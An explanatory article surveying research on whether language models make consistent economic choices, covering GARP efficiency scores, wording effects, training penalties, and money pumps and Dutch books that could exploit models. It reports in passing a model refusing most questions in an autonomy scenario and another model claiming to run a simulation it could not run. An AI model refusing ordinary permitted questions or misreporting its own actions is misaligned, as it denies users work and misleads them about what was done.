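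GPT-3.5's sample answers to the comprehension questions changed with the wording. Chen and colleagues asked how it would divide 100 points between today and next month at the prices in the earlier example. It answered 75 points for today and 25 for next month when they stated returns per point, but 40 for today and 60 for next month when they stated points per dollar.

### A test across wordings

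Researchers could detect such changes by calculating one score for choices made under several wordings. A simple version has four steps:

1. Draw 50 budgets at random and give the model 25 in each wording, in separate conversations.
2. Calculate one score for each set of 25 choices and another for all 50 together.
3. Repeat the procedure with 50 new budgets, again in two conversations but with the same wording in both.
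4. Compare the combined score from the mixed wordings with the one from the single wording, averaged over many repetitions.

Fifty choices form 1,225 pairs, and in the mixed version 625 of these contain one choice from each wording. To show that wording matters, the mixed version has to score lower than the single-wording version with the same number of choices. Adding choices to a run can lower its score but never raise it, so a combined score below the two separate scores could result from the larger number of choices alone.

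The combined score may still barely change if a new wording moves every allocation by 5 points, just as small random errors barely lower it. Researchers should also present identical budgets in both wordings and report how many points the allocations move. Two different answers to the same budget do not by themselves violate GARP, since the agent could be indifferent between them. In GPT-3.5's sample answers about today and next month, the allocation moved by 35 points without violating GARP.

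Andrews proposes a similar approach for both testing and training. A researcher would first generate the formal choice problem, then describe it in several ways and pool the model's answers. A GARP violation between answers to different descriptions would count against the model like any other. In training, the penalty would be 1 minus the efficiency score, so a model would have to choose consistently across descriptions to avoid it. Andrews reports no experiment with this approach.

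Andrews treats roles differently from paraphrases, and recommends keeping the role fixed within each set of choices and testing consistency only within that role. This makes sense because a retiree and a student may have good reasons to invest differently, but nobody has a reason to change their investments when a price of 0.80 dollars per point is restated as 1.25 points per dollar. It is less clear whether choices should stay the same when a description adds information or emphasis, such as praise for a hotel room's view, since that could reasonably affect how much someone values the room.

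Wording may not be the only source of violations in a combined test. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items, such as jokes or people in moral dilemmas. They presented each pair in four wordings and in both orders. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

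Chawla and colleagues checked whether random noise around a single ranking could explain such patterns. If it could, a model that chose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule significantly more than noise would predict, even when the analysis kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, each consistent in itself. Such a model could fail a test that combines wordings even if the wording did not affect its choices, but it would then do just as badly on a test that used only one wording.

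## Model size, reasoning and training for consistency

Larger and newer language models tend to choose more consistently than smaller and older ones, and reasoning before answering usually helps. This seems to be partly because these models settle choices by calculation and give less weight to the details of the situation. A model that treats a budget task as arithmetic gets an efficiency score near 1 regardless of its preferences in other tasks, so the standard task can no longer rank strong models. Developers could also train a model to score well, which would make its score weaker evidence of coherence.

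### Formats that hurt only the small models

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tried putting all 25 tasks in a single prompt and, separately, limiting the model to 21 allocations in steps of 5 points.

| Model | Domain | Standard format | Single prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
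| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

All eight drops for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. Qwen's 0.739 is barely above the average of about 0.72 for random agents on the budgets of Chen and colleagues. The limited menu can't explain the drops in the last column. Rounding to the nearest option moves an allocation by at most 2.5 points, and an agent that divides its points in proportion to the returns would still score at least 0.989 after rounding.

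Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives the model less opportunity to reason step by step. However, in both formats the model writes its answers in sequence and can see the earlier ones. The model may instead be using the wrong task's rates, since it has to find the right pair in a list of 25 for each answer. Suppose asset A returns 0.80 per point and B returns 0.20 in one task, and the rates are reversed in the next. A model that tries to buy only the cheaper asset, but mixes up the two tasks, gets (0, 20) and then (20, 0). Each bundle would have cost only 25 points in the other task, so the score is 0.25. Researchers could check for this by comparing each allocation with the rates in neighboring tasks.

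### Separating size from training

These results don't show that size caused the difference. The four models come from four developers, each with its own training data and methods. The two small models are also the two oldest, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. A better experiment would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way, and models of one size at several training stages.

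Other research suggests that training affects consistency independently of size. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 for cycles in their choices. The models generally had none, and the only cycles were in the "Chat" and "Instruct" versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The small models in the budget experiments had also received this kind of training.

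A small model can also calculate reliably. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took a gamble when its expected value (its probability-weighted average payoff) was higher or lower than that of a sure option.

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took the gamble when its expected value was lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% |
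| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 nano, like GPT-4o mini, is one of OpenAI's small models, but it followed expected value almost perfectly, and slightly more closely than the larger GPT-5.2.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two factors. They tested fifteen OpenAI models, three sizes from each of five generations (GPT-4 to GPT-5.6). Each model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the safe option is its certainty equivalent. The researchers measured how much this amount varied when they repeated the question and when they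 changed its format, such as the order of the options.

Within each generation, larger models gave more stable answers. Within each size, newer models were mostly more stable too, with a few exceptions around GPT-5.4. Size and generation therefore both seem to matter, at least for one developer's models. But each generation combines many changes in data and training, so the result doesn't show which changes helped.

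### Reasoning before choosing

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without this reasoning on four axioms of expected utility theory, which together imply that an agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes.

- **Completeness.** The model compares two options twice, in both orders, and should pick the same one each time.
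- **Transitivity.** It makes all three comparisons among three options, and its choices should not form a cycle.
- **Continuity.** It chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, it should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- **Independence.** Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse the choice.

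Models that reasoned complied with the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. This result is less informative for the last two axioms, because those prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain. Each question then had a correct answer (apart from ties), so a model could pass by doing the arithmetic.

Reasoning had a similar effect when the prompt gave no goal. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Without reasoning, models often responded only weakly to differences in expected value. With reasoning, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model switched sharply between the two options when their expected values were equal. Its choices fit a nearly linear utility function, so an extra dollar was worth about the same however many it already had.

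But the same model almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act afraid. Emotional prompts and direct changes to the model's internal activations lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. Its risk attitude could therefore change a lot while its choices stayed fairly consistent.

A model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, a Qwen3 model had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that it could not receive money, concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. More reasoning also doesn't remove every inconsistency. The preference reversals in *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* persisted in all four models at their highest reasoning settings. *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) found diminishing returns from longer reasoning,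 although it used a different measure of rationality and included mathematics and coding problems.

### Newer models follow the calculation

As OpenAI's models became more stable, they also became more neutral toward risk. In the experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, the gamble had an expected value of 10 tokens. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would have a value of about 9.5 if it gambled when the sure amount was 9 and took the sure amount when it was 10.

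Mikaelson and colleagues think the two trends are related. A model that always follows expected value will be risk neutral, and it will also be stable because the calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Early models were closer to risk neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

However, older models could calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other AI models read the explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the tested models, old and new, had stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. Older models more often followed the story in the prompt instead of the number. Among choices that followed expected value, 35 percent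 of GPT-4o's explanations ignored the story, compared with 93 percent of GPT-5.6's. These explanations may not describe how the models really decided, but they fit the choices. Realistic details had shifted GPT-4o's risk attitude in 10 of the situations tested, and GPT-5.6's in only one, an investment decision.

The same research found that a model can be stable without following expected value. In some scenarios, a low outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models chose cautiously in these scenarios, and their choices hardly changed when the wording did. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that stability depends on whether a model can settle on a single rule, whatever the rule is.

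The trend has exceptions among the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. Its certainty equivalent shifted by 0.43 to 1.46 tokens when the format or wording changed, while those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely shifted. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but higher numbers on this measure mean less stability.) Opus 5 often calculated the expected value and then gave reasons not to follow it, such as a pension fund's duty to its members. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found a different trend on another set of questions, where larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences.

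Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues excluded it from their analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. An efficiency score calculated only from valid answers would not reflect this kind of inconsistency.

### What calculation does to the efficiency score

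In the investment task, maximizing expected value means putting every point into the asset with the higher return, which is one of the simple rules that always score 1. A model can also score 1 in the other domains without any view about the strangers or foods involved, by giving all the money to whichever person receives more dollars per point or buying only the food that costs less per kilogram.

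A model that is unreliable at arithmetic can still score well if it makes mistakes only when the two returns are close. Suppose the returns are 0.62 and 0.60, and the model puts all 100 points in the worse asset. It gets 60 dollars, which it could have got from the better asset for 60/0.62 = 96.8 points. If this is its worst mistake in the run, and it otherwise always buys the better asset, its score cannot be below 0.968. Better arithmetic would raise the score to 1 without making the model's preferences more stable.

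The score can reveal little about how a model behaves in other situations. GPT-4o averaged 1.000 in the risk domain of the budget experiment, but in Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios its risk attitude often changed with the story in the prompt. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since a sensible agent might take fewer risks with medicine than with game tokens. The budget task cannot show whether they were, because it uses one plain scenario throughout.

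A model that is risk neutral in one experiment does not necessarily maximize expected value everywhere. GPT-5.6 was risk neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 percent less than the expected value to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about 10 percent less at $10 and 24 percent less at $10 million. Greater caution at higher stakes can fit a single stable utility function, so this isn't incoherent, but a budget experiment with payoffs of less than $100 would not detect it.

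### When every strong model scores 1

Once two models both score 1.000, the test can't show which is more consistent. Rounding hides some differences, because an average of 1.000 over 100 runs could include one run that scored 0.96. Scores near the maximum also vary so little that trivial differences become statistically significant. In the single-prompt format, Wang and colleagues found significant changes in six of eight comparisons, including increases of 0.006 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for DeepSeek-V3.

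Other economic tests have had this problem. *EconEvals* (2025) gave models a scheduling task at three levels of difficulty. Four models scored perfectly on the easiest version and two on the medium one. On the hard version, scores ranged from 3.2 for GPT-4o to 90.5 for GPT-5.

A harder budget test would need to expose unstable preferences more clearly, not just require harder arithmetic. The single prompt and the menu separated small models from large ones, but this may reflect how well each model handles long lists. Combining choices from several wordings seems more promising, because an agent with stable preferences should find this no harder.

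Researchers could also test a narrower theory, subjective expected utility. Andrews describes a test of it that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito developed in 2015. It checks whether one set of beliefs about probabilities and one utility function for money can explain all of an agent's investments. As of August 2026, nobody appeared to have run such a test on language models.

This test would reject some choices that GARP allows, but the simple rules of splitting points evenly, buying only the cheaper asset, equalizing payoffs and dividing points in proportion to the returns would all pass. Always buying asset A would also pass, because the test allows for a belief that A is almost certain to pay. If both probabilities were fixed at one half, as the investment task states them, always buying A would fail when B has the higher return, but the other rules would still pass.

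### Using the score as a training penalty

Andrews proposes training models to be consistent by penalizing low efficiency scores. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of budget tasks in one setting, such as buying groceries, saving for retirement or dividing time between projects.
2. Give the model a fixed role and collect its allocations.
3. Calculate the efficiency score for the batch and penalize the model by 1 minus the score.

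In its simplest form, the model would then learn to minimize

ordinary training loss + k × (1 − efficiency score),

where k sets how much consistency counts. The two-choice example with a score of 0.8 would add 0.2k. Training would repeat this with new budgets and settings, and a second model could search for tasks on which the first does badly. Nobody has to decide which answers are correct, so the data are cheap to produce.

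Andrews considers the money pump index as an alternative to the efficiency score. The index catches violations that involve ties, which the efficiency score can miss. But a tiny change in a choice can make the index jump, which is awkward for training, while the efficiency score changes continuously.

The score depends only on the worst cycle of choices, so the model can't lower the penalty by fixing milder violations until it has fixed the worst one.

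A model can also bring the penalty to zero by splitting every budget equally, since the penalty does not reward it for taking the goods into account. Andrews emphasizes that consistent choices can serve terrible goals, and presents the penalty as an addition to other training methods.

One common method already assumes a kind of consistency. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their judgments. The standard version gives each answer a number r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

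1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

The reward model gives every answer a single score, so its rankings cannot form a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that assuming a single score per answer is stricter than GARP. This assumption applies to the reward model, but the language model trained with it may still choose inconsistently. Some newer training methods relax the assumption, but as of March 2026, according to the survey, no study had run GARP tests on models trained with them.

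### Training on consistent choices

Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty may interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They also cite research from 2022 that found efficiency scores to be highly sensitive to the design of the measurement. They propose training a model on examples of consistent choices instead.

They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers. They simulated 50,000 agents, each dividing a budget of 100 among three goods 50 times. For each task, the software drew random divisions of the budget until it found one that kept the agent's choices so far consistent with GARP. They then trained a small set of added parameters, about 1 to 2 percent of the total, to predict these agents' choices.

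The test used the real choices of the 154 people in the older three-good investment experiment. The model received each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the upcoming tasks, then predicted up to 15 more choices. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Choices predicted | Random division of the budget | Original Chronos-2 | After training on consistent choices | Reduction from the original |
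|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Over ten choices, the trained model's predictions were better for 121 people and worse for 33. Training on consistent agents helped even though most of these people violated GARP.

It is not clear how much of the improvement came from consistency, because the simulated choices also teach a model that spending must add up to the budget and that people can buy less of a good when its price rises. Aguiar and Kashaev did not compare their model with one trained on agents that keep to the budget but violate GARP. They measured how well Chronos-2 predicted people's choices, not whether it made consistent choices of its own. A model that predicts inconsistent people well should sometimes predict inconsistent choices.

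The simulation also shows that a perfect score is weak evidence of how choices were made. All 50,000 agents satisfied GARP, but none started with a utility function, and their choices were random draws that had passed a filter.

### Why a score means less after training

A high score is evidence of stable preferences only if a model without them would be less likely to get it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 95 percent of models with broadly stable preferences score above 0.99, compared with 20 percent of other models. A score above 0.99 is 4.75 times as likely from a model with stable preferences. If developers train every model on these tasks until 95 percent of each group scores above 0.99, the score no longer helps to tell the groups apart. More generally, a high score becomes weaker evidence whenever training raises the score more easily than it changes how the model chooses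 on other tasks.

Training could still make a model more coherent in general. Buchanan and Foster trained a chosen risk attitude into Llama-3.1-8B, and it carried over to new portfolios of the same kind. To find out whether consistency carries over more widely, researchers would need tests that differ from the training tasks in more than their prices. They could leave whole settings and wordings out of training, start a new conversation for each task, or ask the model to set prices instead of dividing a budget. Andrews suggests training on many settings while a second model searches for failures. This might help consistency spread, but it would leave fewer unfamiliar tasks to test it on.

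## Whether a high score means a model cannot be exploited

A high efficiency score does not show that a language model is safe from exploitation. A perfect score rules out one kind of money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less money and nothing gained), and only for the choices in the run. A model can score 0.99 and still have a violation that could let a trader extract a quarter of the money spent. But several things can stop a trader from exploiting a violation.

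### How a trader profits from a violation

In the two-choice example from the start, an agent spends 10 on (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and 10 on (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Echenique and colleagues imagine a trader who knows this pattern and buys each bundle when the agent is buying the other. Suppose the trader starts with a stock of (2, 4).

| Prices | Sells to the agent | Buys in the market | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
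| (1, 2) | (2, 4) for 10 | (4, 2) for 8 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) for 10 | (2, 4) for 8 | 2 |

The trader ends with the same stock and 4 more in cash. The agent spent 20, so the money pump index is 4/20, or 20 percent.

The same calculation works for longer cycles. Suppose each of the bundles x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ is revealed preferred to the next, and the last is revealed preferred to the first. Writing xₙ₊₁ for x₁, the index is

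MPI = Σₖ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ · xₖ.

Each term in the numerator is the amount the agent could have saved in one task by buying the next bundle in the cycle instead.

In this version of the pump, the agent pays the trader exactly what it would have paid in a shop, so the trader doesn't make the agent any worse off. The index measures the trader's profit, which equals the amount the agent could have saved by buying the same two bundles in the opposite order.

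The same two choices also allow a pump that does leave the agent with less. Suppose the agent holds (5, 2.5) and the trader offers to swap it for (2, 4). The agent should accept, because at prices (1, 2) it chose (2, 4) when (5, 2.5) also cost 10. The trader then offers (4, 2) for the (2, 4). The agent should accept this too, because at prices (2, 1) it chose (4, 2) when (2, 4) was cheaper. It now has a fifth less of both goods than at the start. This pump requires the extra assumption that an agent makes the same choices when it swaps bundles as when it spends a budget.

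### A score of 0.99 with a quarter of spending at risk

The efficiency score and the money pump index can differ greatly for the same choices. Suppose an agent buys (0, 10) at prices (1, 1) and (5, 4.9) at prices (1.51, 0.5).

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 1) | Cost at prices (1.51, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10), bought at prices (1, 1) | 10 | 5 |
| (5, 4.9), bought at prices (1.51, 0.5) | 9.9 | 10 |

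The agent could have saved 0.1 in the first task and 5 in the second by buying the other bundle. Shrinking the budgets by just over 1 percent removes the first comparison and breaks the cycle, so the efficiency score is 0.99. The trader collects both savings, so the money pump index is 5.1/20, or 25.5 percent.

In general, the efficiency score sets a minimum for the index but not a useful maximum. In the cycle that determines the score, the smallest percentage saving in any task is 1 minus the score. The index is the average of all the savings in the cycle, weighted by spending, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. With a score of 0.9, a trader could therefore in principle extract at least 10 percent of spending in some cycle. But with a score of 0.99 from two equal budgets, the index could be anywhere from 1 percent to about 50 percent, because the second saving can be almost any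 size.

Echenique and colleagues give a more extreme case with three purchases. One version of it has these numbers:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the next bundle in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | (0.01, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 10) | (0.0099, 0.0099) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 |

(The amounts in the second bundle are rounded.) The first two comparisons are exact ties, so the score is 1. Yet the agent could have saved 0.99 in the third task out of a total of 1.2, which gives an index of 82.5 percent. More extreme prices bring the index arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Exact ties are very unlikely with random prices, but near ties are still possible and would give a score just below 1 and almost the same index.

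Real violations are usually milder than the ones in these examples. In two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households, Echenique and colleagues found that 396 violated GARP at least once. The index was typically about 6 percent, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. They could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations.

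The index is also hard to summarize, because it applies to one cycle at a time and a list of 26 purchases has about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Researchers therefore often use a partial summary. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, averages the index over cycles of two purchases. An average doesn't show how many violations there were, so an agent with one violation can have the same index as an agent with ten. To judge how much a model could lose, a researcher would want to know the largest amount a trader could extract from the whole run as well as the average.

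### The pumps that a perfect score excludes

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, call a money pump "constrained" if the trader never loses money on any round. If a run satisfies GARP, no trader can use a constrained pump against those choices at those prices, but a trader who accepts a loss on one trade may still profit overall.

The standard investment task allows the other kind. Suppose both assets return 0.50 dollars per point, and an agent puts 50 points in each, for a bundle of (25, 25). In a second task, asset A returns 1.00 dollars per point and B still returns 0.50. The agent puts 20 points in A and 80 in B, for a bundle of (20, 40).

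| Bundle | Cost in the first task | Cost in the second task |
|---|---|---|
| (25, 25), chosen in the first task | 100 | 75 |
| (20, 40), chosen in the second task | 120 | 100 |

The agent could not have afforded (20, 40) in the first task, so there is no cycle and the score is 1. A trader can still profit by selling the bundle the agent chose in each task and buying the other one. In the first task, the trader buys (20, 40) for 120 points and sells (25, 25) for 100, losing 20. In the second, the trader sells (20, 40) for 100 and buys (25, 25) for 75, gaining 25, for an overall profit of 5 points.

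Lanier and colleagues show that an agent is safe from both kinds of pump exactly when its choices maximize U(x) − p · x for some utility function U, as if money had the same value in every task. They don't consider every violation irrational, since an agent may have good reasons to buy more when prices are high, as in the earlier holiday example.

An agent that follows one of the simple rules that always score 1 also meets this stricter condition, as long as its budget stays at 100 points. One such rule is to put half the points in each asset. If a dollar from asset A costs twice as much in the second task as in the first, 50 points' worth of A from the first task costs 100 points in the second, and 50 points' worth from the second costs 25 in the first. Swapping the two purchases would therefore raise their total cost from 100 points to 125. Swapping also raises the total if the price falls,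 so a trader can't gain by buying the bundles in the opposite order. A model that reliably follows such a rule is therefore hard to exploit this way on the standard tasks, whether or not it has real preferences about the goods.

### Exploitation outside the tested choices

A trader dealing with a model can go beyond the tasks in the experiment. The model described earlier, which always divides its points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt, scores 1 under each wording. But a trader who chooses the wording can sell it (48, 3) for 100 points while buying (10, 10) for 83.3, then change the wording and sell it (10, 10) for 100 while buying (48, 3) for 75. The trader collects 41.7 of the 200 points the model spends, so the index is 20.8 percent.

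Separate conversations create the same opportunity. In the earlier example, a model picks one asset at random for each run and buys only that one. Each bundle would have cost 62.5 points in the other task, so the index is 37.5 percent.

Other pumps combine different kinds of question. One could use the reversals described earlier, in which models chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose such a model will buy or sell the riskier gamble for $6 and the safer one for $4. A trader sells it the riskier gamble for $6, then offers to swap that for the safer one. The model accepts because it prefers the safer gamble when choosing between the two. The trader then buys the safer gamble back for $4, leaving the model with neither gamble and $2 less than it started with.

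A seller can also profit from a model whose preferences are perfectly stable. An agent that always puts everything in asset A will keep doing so even if the seller of A cuts the return from 0.80 to 0.10 dollars per point. It then gets 10 dollars instead of 80 without ever violating GARP. A seller could also lie about the return on A, and a model that believed the lie would choose just as consistently.

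Deception is a different problem from a money pump. In the standard arguments, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes them, the exploiter is a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. A money pump works because the agent is inconsistent, so better information about the goods would not necessarily protect the agent. Making a model more consistent would also do little to protect it from a seller who knows more than it does.

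Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's choices form a cycle, a counterparty could systematically extract wealth from the user who delegated the decision. The models they tested had few cycles, but the models' preferences changed with how the options were presented, which a seller can often control.

### Dutch books and incoherent probabilities

The investment task gives the probability that each asset will pay, so a model can score well without forming any beliefs of its own. Most real decisions under uncertainty require such beliefs. Incoherent beliefs expose an agent to another kind of exploitation, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must occur, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If it is willing to bet at those odds, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10, with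 each ticket paying $1 if its outcome occurs. Only one ticket will pay, so the agent is certain to lose 10 cents.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it fits some probability distribution. His theorem provides a consistency test for beliefs, as Afriat's does for budget choices. Researchers can use it to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known.

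Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this method to test 15 models on stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of 14 events built from these ranges, such as the return falling in one range or in either of two. They asked each question in a separate session.

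To measure incoherence, they calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. If qᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 when event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, the profit is

the maximum over all stakes with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1 of the minimum over all outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − qᵢ).

This number also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability.

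In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the last but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

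All 15 models were incoherent. Their averages ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent, GPT-OSS-120B (a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in August 2025), to 19.9 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those in between. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some might do better with more reasoning.

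Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B to find out what affects its coherence:

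- **Related questions.** Adding questions about two stocks at once raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Incoherence was also higher when the questions had closer logical links, even with the same number of questions.
- **Irrelevant remarks.** Most of the seven notes they tried adding to the prompt raised incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one giving a gut feeling of 70 percent.
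- **Instructions and news.** Adding a headline about the company raised incoherence, and so did telling the model how to make the forecast. Adding a count of past returns in each range lowered it.
- **One prompt for all questions.** When the model answered all 14 questions together, the profit fell nearly to zero, about as low as rounding allows.

The last result suggests that the model can give coherent probabilities when it sees how the events are related. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with questions about politics, economics, technology and social events. They tested three models against three rules:

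1. Two descriptions of the same event should have the same probability.
2. The probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes should add up to 1.
3. A broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes.

Each rule had ten scenarios. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when the questions came in separate conversations. When the questions came in a single conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and to one scenario in 30 for the newer Gemma 4 31B. These rates don't measure how much a Dutch book would have earned.

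A model can also lose money by updating its probabilities incorrectly when it learns something. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins from laboratory measurements and gave them all the information needed to calculate the answer. In one case, the correct probability for the most likely protein was 0.967. Gemma 4 gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

Suppose a model calculates in advance that a test result would raise the probability of a claim to 0.97, but states only 0.64 once the result arrives. Before the test, a bettor sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The model pays 97 cents, refundable if the result does not occur. If the result occurs, the bettor buys the ticket back for 64 cents and gains 33 cents. If the model thinks the result has an even chance of occurring, the bettor can also bet it 16.5 cents at even odds that the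 result will not occur. The bettor then makes 16.5 cents either way, by winning the side bet if the result does not occur, or by losing it and keeping the rest of the 33 cents if it does.

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. On a harder protein problem that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code but described running a simulation anyway. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was 0.261. Its four probabilities added up to 1, so nobody could have made a Dutch book from them alone. But a better-informed bettor who sold it a $1 ticket on that protein for 84.7 cents would have gained 58.6 cents on average. When the model had a tool for running code, it estimated 0.266.

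Researchers have also built money pumps against language models. *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) observes that Dutch books can directly exploit incoherent probabilities, and that money pumps can do the same with rankings that form a cycle. Together, these tests make it likely that current models are open to some Dutch books when each question starts a new conversation. They provide less evidence about money pumps, because the strongest results concern probabilities rather than preferences over goods.

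*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using Dutch books to train models as well as to test them. It presents this as the step that Andrews and Sarkar left open, since they only measured incoherence. As with a penalty on the efficiency score, such training could make forecasts more coherent without making them more accurate.

### What a trader needs in practice

Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders could drive inconsistent consumers out of a market. To make money from a violation, a trader has to know the pattern, the agent has to accept each trade, and the pattern has to last until the trades are complete. The profit also has to exceed the trading costs. A fee of 0.3 percent of the amount staked would eliminate the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, but not the 19.9 percent profit against Mistral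 Small 3.2.

Human shoppers are hard to exploit because a trader can rarely predict exactly what they will buy. A language model is easier to study because a trader who can use the same model can put thousands of questions to a copy and look for violations before making a real offer. The model's answers may also be stable, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. But the target may have a different system prompt or other information in its context, and its developer may update it, so a pattern found in a copy may not carry over.

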